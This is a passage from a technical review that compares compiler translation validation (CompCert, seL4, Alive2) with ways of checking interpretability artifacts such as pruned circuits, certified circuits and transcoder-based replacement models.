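The delay came from how the validators compared expressions. If each instruction adds the previous result to itself, the written-out expression doubles every time, and after 30 instructions it contains more than a billion copies of the starting value. According to *Formally Verified Superblock Scheduling*, this is why the main version of CompCert never included this checker. In 2020, Six and colleagues solved the problem by storing each repeated part only once. *Formally Verifying Optimizations with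 Block Simulations* extends their approach to optimisations that GCC had and CompCert still lacked.

### Validating the seL4 kernel

seL4 is a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other software on a machine can do. Researchers had proved that its C code, about 9,500 lines, meets its specification, but this proof didn't cover the compiler. Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), tried CompCert and found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's proof and the kernel's proof used different proof assistants and different formal accounts of C, which might disagree where the kernel deliberately breaks the rules of the language. A verified tool fits into a chain only if the neighbouring links give the shared artifact the same meaning.

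They decided to validate the output of ordinary GCC for this one program. Their tools translate the C code and the machine code into a common language of simple steps and branches. For each function, SMT solvers then look for matching inputs that lead to different outputs. A solver can't check an unlimited number of loop iterations, so a search program guesses how the iterations of the two loops correspond, and the solvers try to prove the guess by induction. Nobody has to trust the search program, because a wrong guess wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

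The table shows the results at a lower and a higher level of optimisation.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Aborted | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At optimization level 1, the tool proved 90 percent of the pairs. Of the 26 it aborted, 21 were functions that control the hardware directly, which the original proof had also left out. At level 2 it proved only 64 percent. Most of the 18 failures occurred because GCC had restructured loops and the search could not match them up. Sewell and colleagues found no compiler bugs, so the failures seem to reflect the validator's limits. Compiling at level 1 avoids the level 2 failures but makes some kernel operations 15 to 20 percent slower.

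They also changed the kernel's source code in a few places so that the proofs would succeed. One function chose between many cases inside a loop, and the number of possible paths grew so fast that the solvers never finished. They replaced that choice with a call that handled only the relevant case.

### What happens when validation fails

No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike, so a validator that never accepts a wrong translation must reject some correct ones. Specialising the validator can reduce these false alarms. Tristan and Leroy believe but haven't proved that their validators raise none for passes that only rearrange, merge or copy instructions within certain stretches of code.

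Alive2, a validator for LLVM, makes a different compromise. LLVM has about 2.6 million lines of code, and Lopes, Lee and colleagues (*Alive2*, 2021) considered a full proof of its correctness impractical. They wanted developers to use the tool, so they aimed for no false alarms and accepted that it would miss some bugs. Alive2 follows each loop for a limited number of iterations and stops when it runs out of time or memory. If it reports success, the two versions of the code agree within these bounds, but they could still differ in a later iteration.

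Running Alive2 on LLVM's own tests led to reports of 47 new bugs, and developers had fixed 28 of them by publication. Lopes and colleagues also tried it on 36 bugs that other people had reported, and it caught 29. Of the seven it missed, one appeared only after about 65,000 iterations of a loop, and five depended on function calls that changed certain variables, which Alive2 assumed couldn't happen.

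They then ran Alive2 while compiling five real programs, including the database SQLite. Across all five, LLVM's passes changed about 24,000 functions, counting a function again whenever a pass or a group of passes changed it. Alive2 gave these results:

- It proved about 22 percent correct.
- It found a violation in 84 cases, or about 0.3 percent.
- It ran out of time or memory on about 24 percent.
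- About 53 percent used features that it did not support.

The most common result by far was no answer. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5 percent.

If a validator returns a counterexample, a user can run both the original and the translation on it. A real difference means that either the translation or the specification is wrong. For instance, LLVM's manual was vague about an instruction that chooses between two values. It had at least five possible interpretations, and different parts of the compiler used different ones. The developers had to agree on a meaning before anyone could say which parts were wrong.

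Similarly, the quote program might disagree with the circuit on a text that has no opening quote. Then either the program is wrong or the declared domain should have excluded such texts. Excluding them afterwards is legitimate only if the explanation states the narrower claim. Otherwise, a user could make any program pass by removing the texts on which it fails.

When a validator returns no answer, users can simplify the artifacts, as Sewell and colleagues did, or settle for a less ambitious translation. For a circuit, this might mean a smaller surrogate or shorter prompts. Users can also test on a sample, but then the link no longer has a proof.

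A failed end-to-end check may not reveal where the error is. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) built a validator for the part of LLVM that produces code for 64-bit ARM processors, and found 45 new bugs. Their tool translates the machine code back into LLVM's intermediate language, simplifies it and compares it with the original. If the comparison fails, the error may be in LLVM's translation, the translation back or the simplification. Likewise, if a program does not match a model, the error could be in any step between them, so checking steps separately is still useful even when an end-to-end check is possible.

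### Applying the choice to interpretability

A tool can be proved correct only if its results are always correct. Compiler writers design each pass to preserve a program's meaning, so proving that it does may be possible. Pruning keeps whatever scores well on the task. Drori's pronoun circuits failed on prompts that the full model usually got right, so nobody can prove that pruning always returns a circuit that agrees with the model. Training a surrogate reduces its average error on the training inputs but doesn't limit its errors elsewhere, and a language model asked for a program may return anything.

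Some weaker theorems would be true, such as one stating that a search returns a circuit only if its average loss on the given prompts is at most 0.15. But this theorem only describes a check the search runs before it stops.

Tristan and Leroy's theorem applies here because it assumes nothing about the translator. In `safe_compile`, we can replace the compiler with a circuit search, a training run or a language model, and the validator with a verified checker for the stated relation and domain. The combined tool then never returns an artifact that violates the relation on that domain. It may return nothing, and we need experiments to measure how often that happens.

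A checker that covers the whole domain also lets a search make unlimited attempts without raising the risk of accepting a faulty circuit, whereas with sampling that risk grows with each attempt. Suppose a search proposes 100 circuits that each fail on 1 percent of prompts, and each is tested on its own 300 fresh prompts. Each circuit has about a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 99 percent. A search that keeps the first circuit to pass would probably return a faulty one. An exhaustive check or a proof would reject every faulty circuit, however many the search proposed.

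The parts that people can verify once are those that do the same job for every model:

- **Checkers.** A program that compares two artifacts on every short sequence needs a proof that it really goes through all of them.
- **Encoders.** These turn a network into conditions for a solver, and the proof has to show that the conditions describe the network faithfully. If an encoder leaves out some of the network's behaviour, the solver may find no disagreement where one exists. CompCert's incomplete description of the processor was a mistake of this sort.
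- **Composition theorems.** Andric's Lean proof about error bounds already covers every network that meets its assumptions.

Solvers are also part of the shared machinery, and they can be wrong too. Lopes and colleagues ran into six bugs that could make the solver Z3 give wrong answers.

The two routes compare as follows.

| | Check each result | Verify the tool once |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | one pair of artifacts on a declared domain | every input the tool accepts |
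| Cost per use | a new check every time, from seconds to hours | little beyond running the tool |
| Effect of a model update | old results no longer apply, and the check must run again | the proof still holds if the tool accepts the new model, but the tool must run again |
| Behaviour on failure | a counterexample, a false alarm or no answer | the tool reports an error, or nobody can complete its proof |

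Developers often retrain and adjust models, and after any change to the weights, a circuit that matched the old model may not match the new one. Berger and colleagues describe the same problem with compilers. Safety-critical projects keep one compiler version for the whole life of a product because they know its faults and how to work around them. Part of Berger and colleagues' aim was to help such projects trust newer versions. In interpretability, automatic checks could let people re-examine an explanation after every update instead of keeping an old model in service.

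Validators also need maintenance. Sewell and colleagues had to adjust theirs each time they switched to another version of GCC. *seL4's Binary Verification Story* (Spinale, 2025) describes a rewrite to catch up with changes in both seL4 and GCC. The new checking phase was complete, but work continued on the search for matching loops. A circuit checker might likewise need new code for a model with a different kind of attention layer, but probably not for new weights in the same architecture.

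Compiler researchers largely agree on what a translation should preserve because programming languages have manuals that define, however vaguely, what a program means. Interpretability has no comparable reference for what a circuit should preserve. A verified checker that tests whether a circuit preserves the model's top choice would be no use to someone who wants to know about the model's probabilities.

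### What AI-written proofs change

Verification used to require years of expert work, which limited it to a few important systems. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof a language model writes, and the model can try again. An unverified compiler with a verified validator works the same way, except that here the untrusted part writes the proof. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the coding agent Claude Code, then new, could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person to manage the project.

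In interpretability, using language models to write proofs would most clearly save work on checkers and encoders. If a model can write most of a validator proof that once took a person-year, small research groups could build verified checkers for their own pipelines. It might also become practical to write a separate proof for each circuit and deliver it as a certificate, as in proof-carrying code. Circuit searches and surrogate training would still need a check on every result, because they can return wrong results and so can't be proved correct in general.

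People still have to read what a proof claims. In CompCert, a proof checker can check the 76 percent of the lines that are proof, whoever wrote them. It can't check whether the 10 percent that specify the languages describe C and the processor correctly, and one of the errors that Csmith exposed was in that part. In a circuit checker, the corresponding lines define the relation, the domain and the tolerance. If they require only a low average loss on prompts with one male and one female name, the circuit checker would still accept Drori's faulty circuits, even with a flawless proof.

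## Can a pruned circuit be proved to agree with the full model?

Researchers have proved that a pruned circuit agrees with the full model for small image classifiers, but each proof covers only slight changes to a few images. For language models, researchers usually test the agreement instead, and the result depends heavily on how they ablate the rest of the network.

### Removing parts while a score holds

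Automated circuit discovery starts with the whole network and removes whatever the behaviour doesn't seem to need. ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes through the components one at a time. It ablates a component and leaves it out for good if the output changes little enough. In outline:

```
def discover(model, is_faithful):
    circuit = set(model.components)
    for c in model.components:
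        if is_faithful(circuit - {c}, model):
            circuit = circuit - {c}
    return circuit
```

Other methods avoid testing each component separately. EAP-IG, for example, uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters and keeps the top-scoring fraction.

The check `is_faithful` is usually a score on a sample of prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into the ablation behind such a score:

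- how finely to divide the model (layers, attention heads, neurons)
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to put in
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

Their main example is a circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The score is the share of the model's preference that the circuit recovers:

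100 × (circuit's logit for Mary − its logit for John) / (model's logit for Mary − its logit for John)

If the model favours Mary by 4 and the circuit favours her by 3, the score is 75 percent. The researchers who found this circuit described it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Ablating only nodes leaves every connection between the remaining nodes in place, including those outside the circuit. In a forum post with the same title, Miller and colleagues report that, under a more precise test, this circuit and one for completing documentation in code were much less faithful than the original studies had reported.

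The values given to ablated parts matter because averages and activations from other prompts erase only what varies between prompts. In the quote task, every prompt has an open string. If the ablated parts take their average over these prompts, they still signal that a string is open, so the circuit only has to determine the type of quote. Gao and colleagues instead averaged over all the training text, so their circuit may also have to detect that a string is open. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, and that a set of prompts has no single correct circuit.

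An average score can also hide bad failures. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks at the inputs on which three published circuits, including the IOI circuit, diverge most from the full model. This is a stricter test than an average score, but it can only expose failures on inputs that someone tries.

### Proving agreement over a region

A pruned circuit can agree with the full model on one input and disagree on another very close to it. Suppose a model computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and a circuit keeps only the first unit and sets the second to zero. At x = 0.95 both output 0.95. At x = 1.05 the model outputs 1.10 and the circuit outputs 1.05.

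Hadad and colleagues replace the score in the discovery loop with a proof that the circuit is input-robust, meaning its output stays within δ of the model's for every input in a region. Each region is a small box around a sample image, where every pixel value may shift by up to a fixed amount.

Neural network verifiers normally take a single network and a claim about its outputs. To compare two networks, Hadad and colleagues copy the circuit, fix everything outside it at the ablation values, and place the copy beside the full model so that both receive the same input. The combined network outputs both sets of logits, and the verifier has to prove that they differ by at most δ for every input in the region.

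In the toy example, the two outputs differ by ReLU(x − 1). For x between 0.9 and 1.1, x − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the difference lies between 0 and 0.1. This proves agreement for δ = 0.1. The claim is false for δ = 0.05 because the outputs differ by 0.1 at x = 1.1.

For real networks, they used α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. It computes linear bounds on the values a network can produce and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Loose bounds can prevent it from proving a true claim but can't make it accept a false one.

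The experiments covered four small vision networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth helps an aircraft taxi along a runway (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others. Each circuit had to match the model on inputs around just three images, which for the classifiers all came from a single class. For comparison, an ordinary search checked the same tolerance δ only on the three images themselves. Both searches set removed components to zero.

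| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All the certified circuits were robust, as the method requires. They had only about one to three more components than the sampled ones, so the main drawback was the extra computing time. The percentages exclude the 1 to 5 percent of cases in which the verifier timed out on the sampled circuit.

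The regions are tiny, though. In the MNIST experiment, a pixel could shift by only 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, which made them hardly simpler than the full model.

The tolerance also covers less than it might seem. For the classifiers, it applies only to the logit of the correct class, which may move by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by up to 5 on GTSRB. The other logits can move freely, so a certified circuit may still choose a different class from the model. Hadad and colleagues tried two other relations on MNIST:

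- **Winner against runner-up.** The circuit had to keep at least half of the model's original margin between its top two classes. Certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, and 73 percent of the sampled ones passed. A third class could still overtake both.
- **All logits.** Every logit had to stay within 4 of the model's. Only 6 percent of the sampled circuits passed, and the certified ones averaged 28.1 of the 31 neurons. Even this guarantees the same choice only where the model's margin exceeds 8.

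### Varying the ablation instead of the input

The proof for an input-robust circuit covers only one set of ablation values, such as zeros. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second property, patching robustness, which fixes the circuit's input and varies the values of the components outside the circuit. The circuit's output must stay within δ of the model's for all the values that those components can take when the model runs on some input in a region.

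The stacked network now takes two inputs, x and z. The circuit runs on the original image x, and the full model runs on z, which can be any image from the region. Extra wiring copies the full model's activations outside the circuit into the circuit's run. The verifier checks every z in the region at once.

Circuits found with zero ablation passed this test in 38 to 58 percent of cases, and those found with mean ablation in 33 to 63 percent. A certified search took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, and the comparison leaves out the 31 percent of cases in which the verifier timed out.

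This guarantee is weaker when the region is small, because the replacement values come from images almost identical to x. A removed component then behaves nearly as it did before, so much of the information about x can bypass the circuit. If the region contains only x, even an empty circuit would satisfy the guarantee. In a later experiment that required both kinds of robustness, the search once returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded from the results. The IOI tests are stricter in this respect because their replacement values come from prompts with different names.

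### Four meanings of "minimal"

People find small circuits easier to read, so researchers often ask for a minimal one. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings with a toy network of six nodes. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its output combines all six nodes with XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂
- v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

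Equal nodes cancel, so the network computes x₂. A circuit passes if it also computes x₂ on all four inputs.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular node breaks it | all six nodes |
| Locally minimal | removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no passing circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

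The six-node circuit breaks without v₁ but doesn't need v₆. (Hadad and colleagues give v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example, but removing any one of those five nodes breaks that circuit, so it is also locally minimal.) The locally minimal circuit still works if v₂ and v₃ are both removed, because they cancel each other out. The last two circuits in the table share no nodes, although both compute x₂.

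A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck when components cancel each other out. In another of their examples, a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output for positive x, so the search returns the whole network, even though the last term alone computes the same function.

The problem disappears if the check is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The XOR check isn't monotonic, because adding v₂ to v₁ turns a pass into a fail. With a monotonic check, a single pass through the components always yields a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller passing circuit lacking one of its components, c. When the search considered c, the circuit it held, minus c, contained this smaller circuit, so it would have passed and the search would have removed c.

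Hadad and colleagues prove that their check is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness at once and the region for replacement values contains the region for inputs. A component added to the circuit then takes its natural value instead of a replacement. That value was already among the permitted replacements, so adding the component can't cause a new failure. The proof also assumes that some single input can produce any mixture of activity from different inputs. This may not hold in real networks, because the neurons in one layer constrain those in the next.

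Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Its size can be compared with a lower limit computed from blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal makes the full model fail the check. If the check is monotonic, every passing circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so it must be at least as large as the smallest selection that includes a member of each. On the MNIST network, some circuits from the simple search were exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would pass. Computing the limit took thousands of verifier calls per image, even with blocking sets of at most three neurons.

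### A certificate for stability

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) certifies a different property, stability. Discovery methods often return a different circuit after a few of the examples that represent a concept are swapped. The paper guarantees that the choice of components is stable under a limited number of such edits, whichever discovery method produced it.

The procedure randomly deletes each example with probability p, runs the discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run counts as a vote on which components belong in the circuit. A component is included if its true share of votes is above a threshold τ, such as 95 percent, and excluded if the share is below 1 − τ. If the share is in between, the procedure abstains, which also excludes the component. The 1,000 runs establish these decisions with 99.9 percent confidence.

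The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If someone changes r examples, a run deletes all r of them with probability pʳ and then proceeds exactly as it would have without the changes. The edits can therefore move a component's share of votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, which allows

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p

edits, rounded down. For image classes, with p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this is a single edit. For a task in which GPT-2 Small has to continue a span of years ("Greater-Than"), p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9 give 50 edits. The large number comes from extreme deletion: out of 100 prompts, the average run keeps one.

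The proof shows that a certified component keeps a majority of the votes after the edits, but not that it would clear the threshold τ again, so a second certification on the edited examples might abstain on it.

This method scales much better than verification because it only requires running the discovery method. With cached intermediate results, certifying a circuit in the image classifier ResNet-101 took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for a single ordinary run. On GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits for three tasks and the larger circuits from plain EAP-IG were right on every test prompt that resembled the ones used to find them. The certified IOI circuit kept 12.9 percent of the model's 32,491 edges, compared with 30 percent without certification. Those roughly 4,200 edges are still far more than the 9 in the sparse model's quote circuit. On prompts with added distractions, accuracy on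 a harder version of the IOI task fell to 91 percent for the certified circuits and 85 percent for the plain ones.

Stability doesn't imply agreement with the model. A discovery method that ignored the examples and always returned the same ten components would be perfectly stable, however badly those components matched the model. The results for images show how far apart the two properties can be:

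| Images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (used to find the circuits) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits had an accuracy of 94 percent, averaged over classes, and the model had 7 percent. The circuits and the model must therefore have given different answers on at least 87 percent of the images, counting every class equally.

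Anani and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as a success because they want circuits that capture a concept such as "crocodile" and leave out misleading cues. But anyone who wants to know why the model fails on these images needs a circuit that also fails on them. The test is also easy for a circuit that specialises in one class. It contains only images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 percent on crocodiles.

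### How hard the search is

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with network size. It proves its results for MLPs in which every neuron is a separate component. Since transformers contain MLP layers, the results are also relevant to neuron-level circuits in language models.

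Finding a circuit with at most k neurons that gives the model's output on a single input is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking a proposed circuit is easy because one can run it, but even a network with 31 neurons has about 2 billion possible circuits.

If the circuit has to match the model on *all* inputs, even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard, and the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. Both versions of the problem remain hard for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues prove that even finding a circuit close to the smallest size is intractable under every notion of approximation they considered.

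Quasi-minimal circuits for one input are easy to find. If components are removed one at a time in some fixed order, the circuit passes at the start and fails by the end, so at some point removing one more component turns a pass into a failure. Binary search finds such a point in about 7 checks for 72 components. The circuit just before the failure contains one component known to be essential, plus any number that may be superfluous.

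Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of algorithms such as ACDC. These algorithms run in reasonable time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such circuits can look right on the tested inputs but fail on others or contain many unnecessary components.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. For the single-input version, they suggest translating the problem into logical constraints for SAT solvers, which often work well on NP-complete problems in practice. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the version for all inputs can't be translated this way efficiently.

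An end-to-end guarantee needs a circuit that provably agrees with the model on the declared domain, but it doesn't have to be the smallest such circuit. A fast search can propose a circuit and a verifier can then check it once, as in `safe_compile`. Applied to the sampled circuits of Hadad and colleagues, this method would have returned a certified circuit in 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases and nothing in the rest. A search that calls the verifier before every removal succeeds more often, but on the edges of GPT-2 Small it would need 32,491 calls. If each call took 45 seconds, the limit Hadad and colleagues set for case splitting, finding one circuit would take about 17 days.

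The harder obstacle is checking even one candidate circuit. Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, and although the best verifiers now handle image networks with millions of weights, Hadad and colleagues still count transformers among the major challenges. Work on larger language models has reduced the computation needed to search for circuits. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, introduces CircuitLasso and works out when it takes less computation than EAP-IG. A faster search yields more candidates, but each still needs a check, and a candidate can fail narrowly, as Somani's quote circuit did.

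## How much of the model does a replacement model account for?

Researchers at Anthropic train a surrogate that roughly imitates a large language model on all text, then correct it to match the model exactly on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Without the corrections, the best surrogate for a smaller research model matched that model's top token on only half of the test prompts. The corrections close this gap because they contain everything the surrogate got wrong on the given prompt.

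### Training the surrogate

The surrogate consists of transcoders, which imitate MLP layers with few active units. Researchers call these units features, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as the word "digital". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one:

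a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_{1→l} a_1 + D_{2→l} a_2 + … + D_{l→l} a_l

Here x_l is the stream that enters MLP layer l, a_l lists the layer's feature activations, and ŷ_l is the imitation of the layer's output. E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of ŷ_l, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

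The largest transcoder for the 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features and 235 active per token had an error of 21.7 percent.

A replacement model is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's approximation. The attention layers work as usual, but each transcoder now receives the errors of earlier ones, which were not present in its training. In this test, the 18-layer model's best replacement matched the original's top token half the time. This figure is probably lower than it would be on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts where the model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a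 review from November 2026, still gives about 50 percent.

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with an image model. Replacing only late layers kept performance close to the original model's, but performance fell when the replacement covered all layers and all parts of the image.

Because the 18-layer replacement model so often picks a different token from the original, Ameisen and colleagues don't use it to explain prompts.

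### An exact match by construction

They use a *local* replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, along with the factors by which its normalisation layers rescale the stream. The local replacement model reuses these recorded values instead of computing its own. At every layer and token position, it also adds an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation:

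e = MLP(x₀) − T(x₀)

T is the transcoder's imitation of the MLP, x₀ is the MLP's input on this prompt, and e is the error term. Since T(x₀) + e equals MLP(x₀), the first layer's output exactly matches the original model's. The second layer then receives the same input as in the original model, and its own error term corrects its output. The same is true of each later layer, up to the logits.

The argument holds for any T. Suppose a layer squares its input and the surrogate doubles it. On an input of 3, the layer returns 9 and the surrogate returns 6, so adding an error term of 3 makes them match. A surrogate that always returned zero would match equally well with an error term of 9. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the error terms as unique to the given input, and on other inputs the match can fail. If the input changes to 4 and the error term stays at 3, the doubling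 surrogate plus the error term gives 11, but the layer returns 16.

A compiler could pass a per-run check in the same way. Suppose it can add a correction to the compiled program's output on one particular input, equal to the difference between the right output and the program's output. A validator that checks only whether the corrected output is right on that input will accept any translation, even an empty program.

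The exact match is still useful because it ensures that the calculation under study ends in the model's real output, and it keeps the unexplained part separate and labelled so that researchers can measure it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the match to that of a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it further away. They don't treat it as evidence that the two models work alike.

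*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image generators. The local replacement model was as exact for one generator as for the others, but intervening on the features the graph picked out still destroyed about a third of the objects in its images.

### The attribution graph and its scores

The next artifact is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the parts of the local replacement model influence one another on the prompt. It has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, active features, error terms and output logits. With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's input before the threshold is a plain sum, so each edge can have an exact weight:

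edge weight = activation of the source × weight from source to target

In one example, the model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to a feature that promotes "DAG".

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so influence cannot be traced back past them. Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the edge weights, rescaled so that the inputs to each node add up to one.

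- **The replacement score** is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node.
- **The completeness score** is the average share of a node's inputs that come from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output.

Suppose a logit receives 80 percent of its input from one feature and 20 percent from an error node. The feature receives 70 percent of its input from tokens and 30 percent from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. The completeness score averages the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with weight 1 for the logit and 0.8 for the feature. This gives (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8, or about 76 percent. Completeness is higher because it counts all of the feature's input to the logit, even though part of the feature's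 own input comes from an error node.

The 18-layer model continues the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". On this prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much transcoders have improved. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score, but the results were unstable.

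The completeness score uses absolute values, so it counts influences that cancel, and a score of 0.95 does not mean that the features produce 95 percent of the behaviour. If a node receives +5 and −5 from two features and +1 from an error term, the features supply 10/11, or 91 percent, of its input by this measure, but its total input would be zero without the error term.

Some prompts produce graphs with almost nothing to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show where the refusal came from. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

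### Pruning and grouping

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The pruning procedure ranks nodes by their total influence on the output over all paths and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80 percent of that influence. It then keeps the edges that carry about 98 percent of the remaining influence. Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to balance graph size against keeping important paths. The open-source version in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 and 95 percent in its example.

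A pruned node counts as an error when they recalculate the scores. For a prompt about the made-up "International Advanced Security Group", the node threshold had the following effect:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Running the surrogate with only the selected features is a harder test than adding up their influence. Chen, He and Mesgarani ran this test on the IOI task in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (2026). They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each circuit recovered, from 0 for a corrupted prompt to 1 for the full model. With their best selection method, 50 features per prompt recovered an average of 0.30 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 on Gemma-2-2B. With 200 features, the averages were 0.43 and 0.55, and results varied widely between prompts. They consider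 circuits of 400 or more features too large for people to understand.

Even 55 nodes are hard to take in, so researchers group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and label each group. For instance, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D matters for the acronym, so they can be grouped together. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

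The diagrams in the paper's case studies are smaller still, showing only selected parts of the pruned graph and leaving out "boring" but necessary features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for. The completeness scores therefore apply to an earlier graph, not to the diagrams most readers see.

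Labels can also suggest features that don't exist. Several features promoted the word "during" and could naturally be labeled "say 'during'", but across twelve prompts that Haiku completed with this word, no single feature was active every time.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph shows what information an attention head copies between positions, but not why the head attends to the position it copies from. Sometimes that missing reason is the whole explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding an earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. Haiku's graph for this prompt has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show the search for "Aunt".

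Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced Haiku's answer, B, to a feature on the option labelled B, but it left out the attention step that identified 1945 as correct. Missing attention steps don't lower the completeness score because the graph has no error nodes for them.

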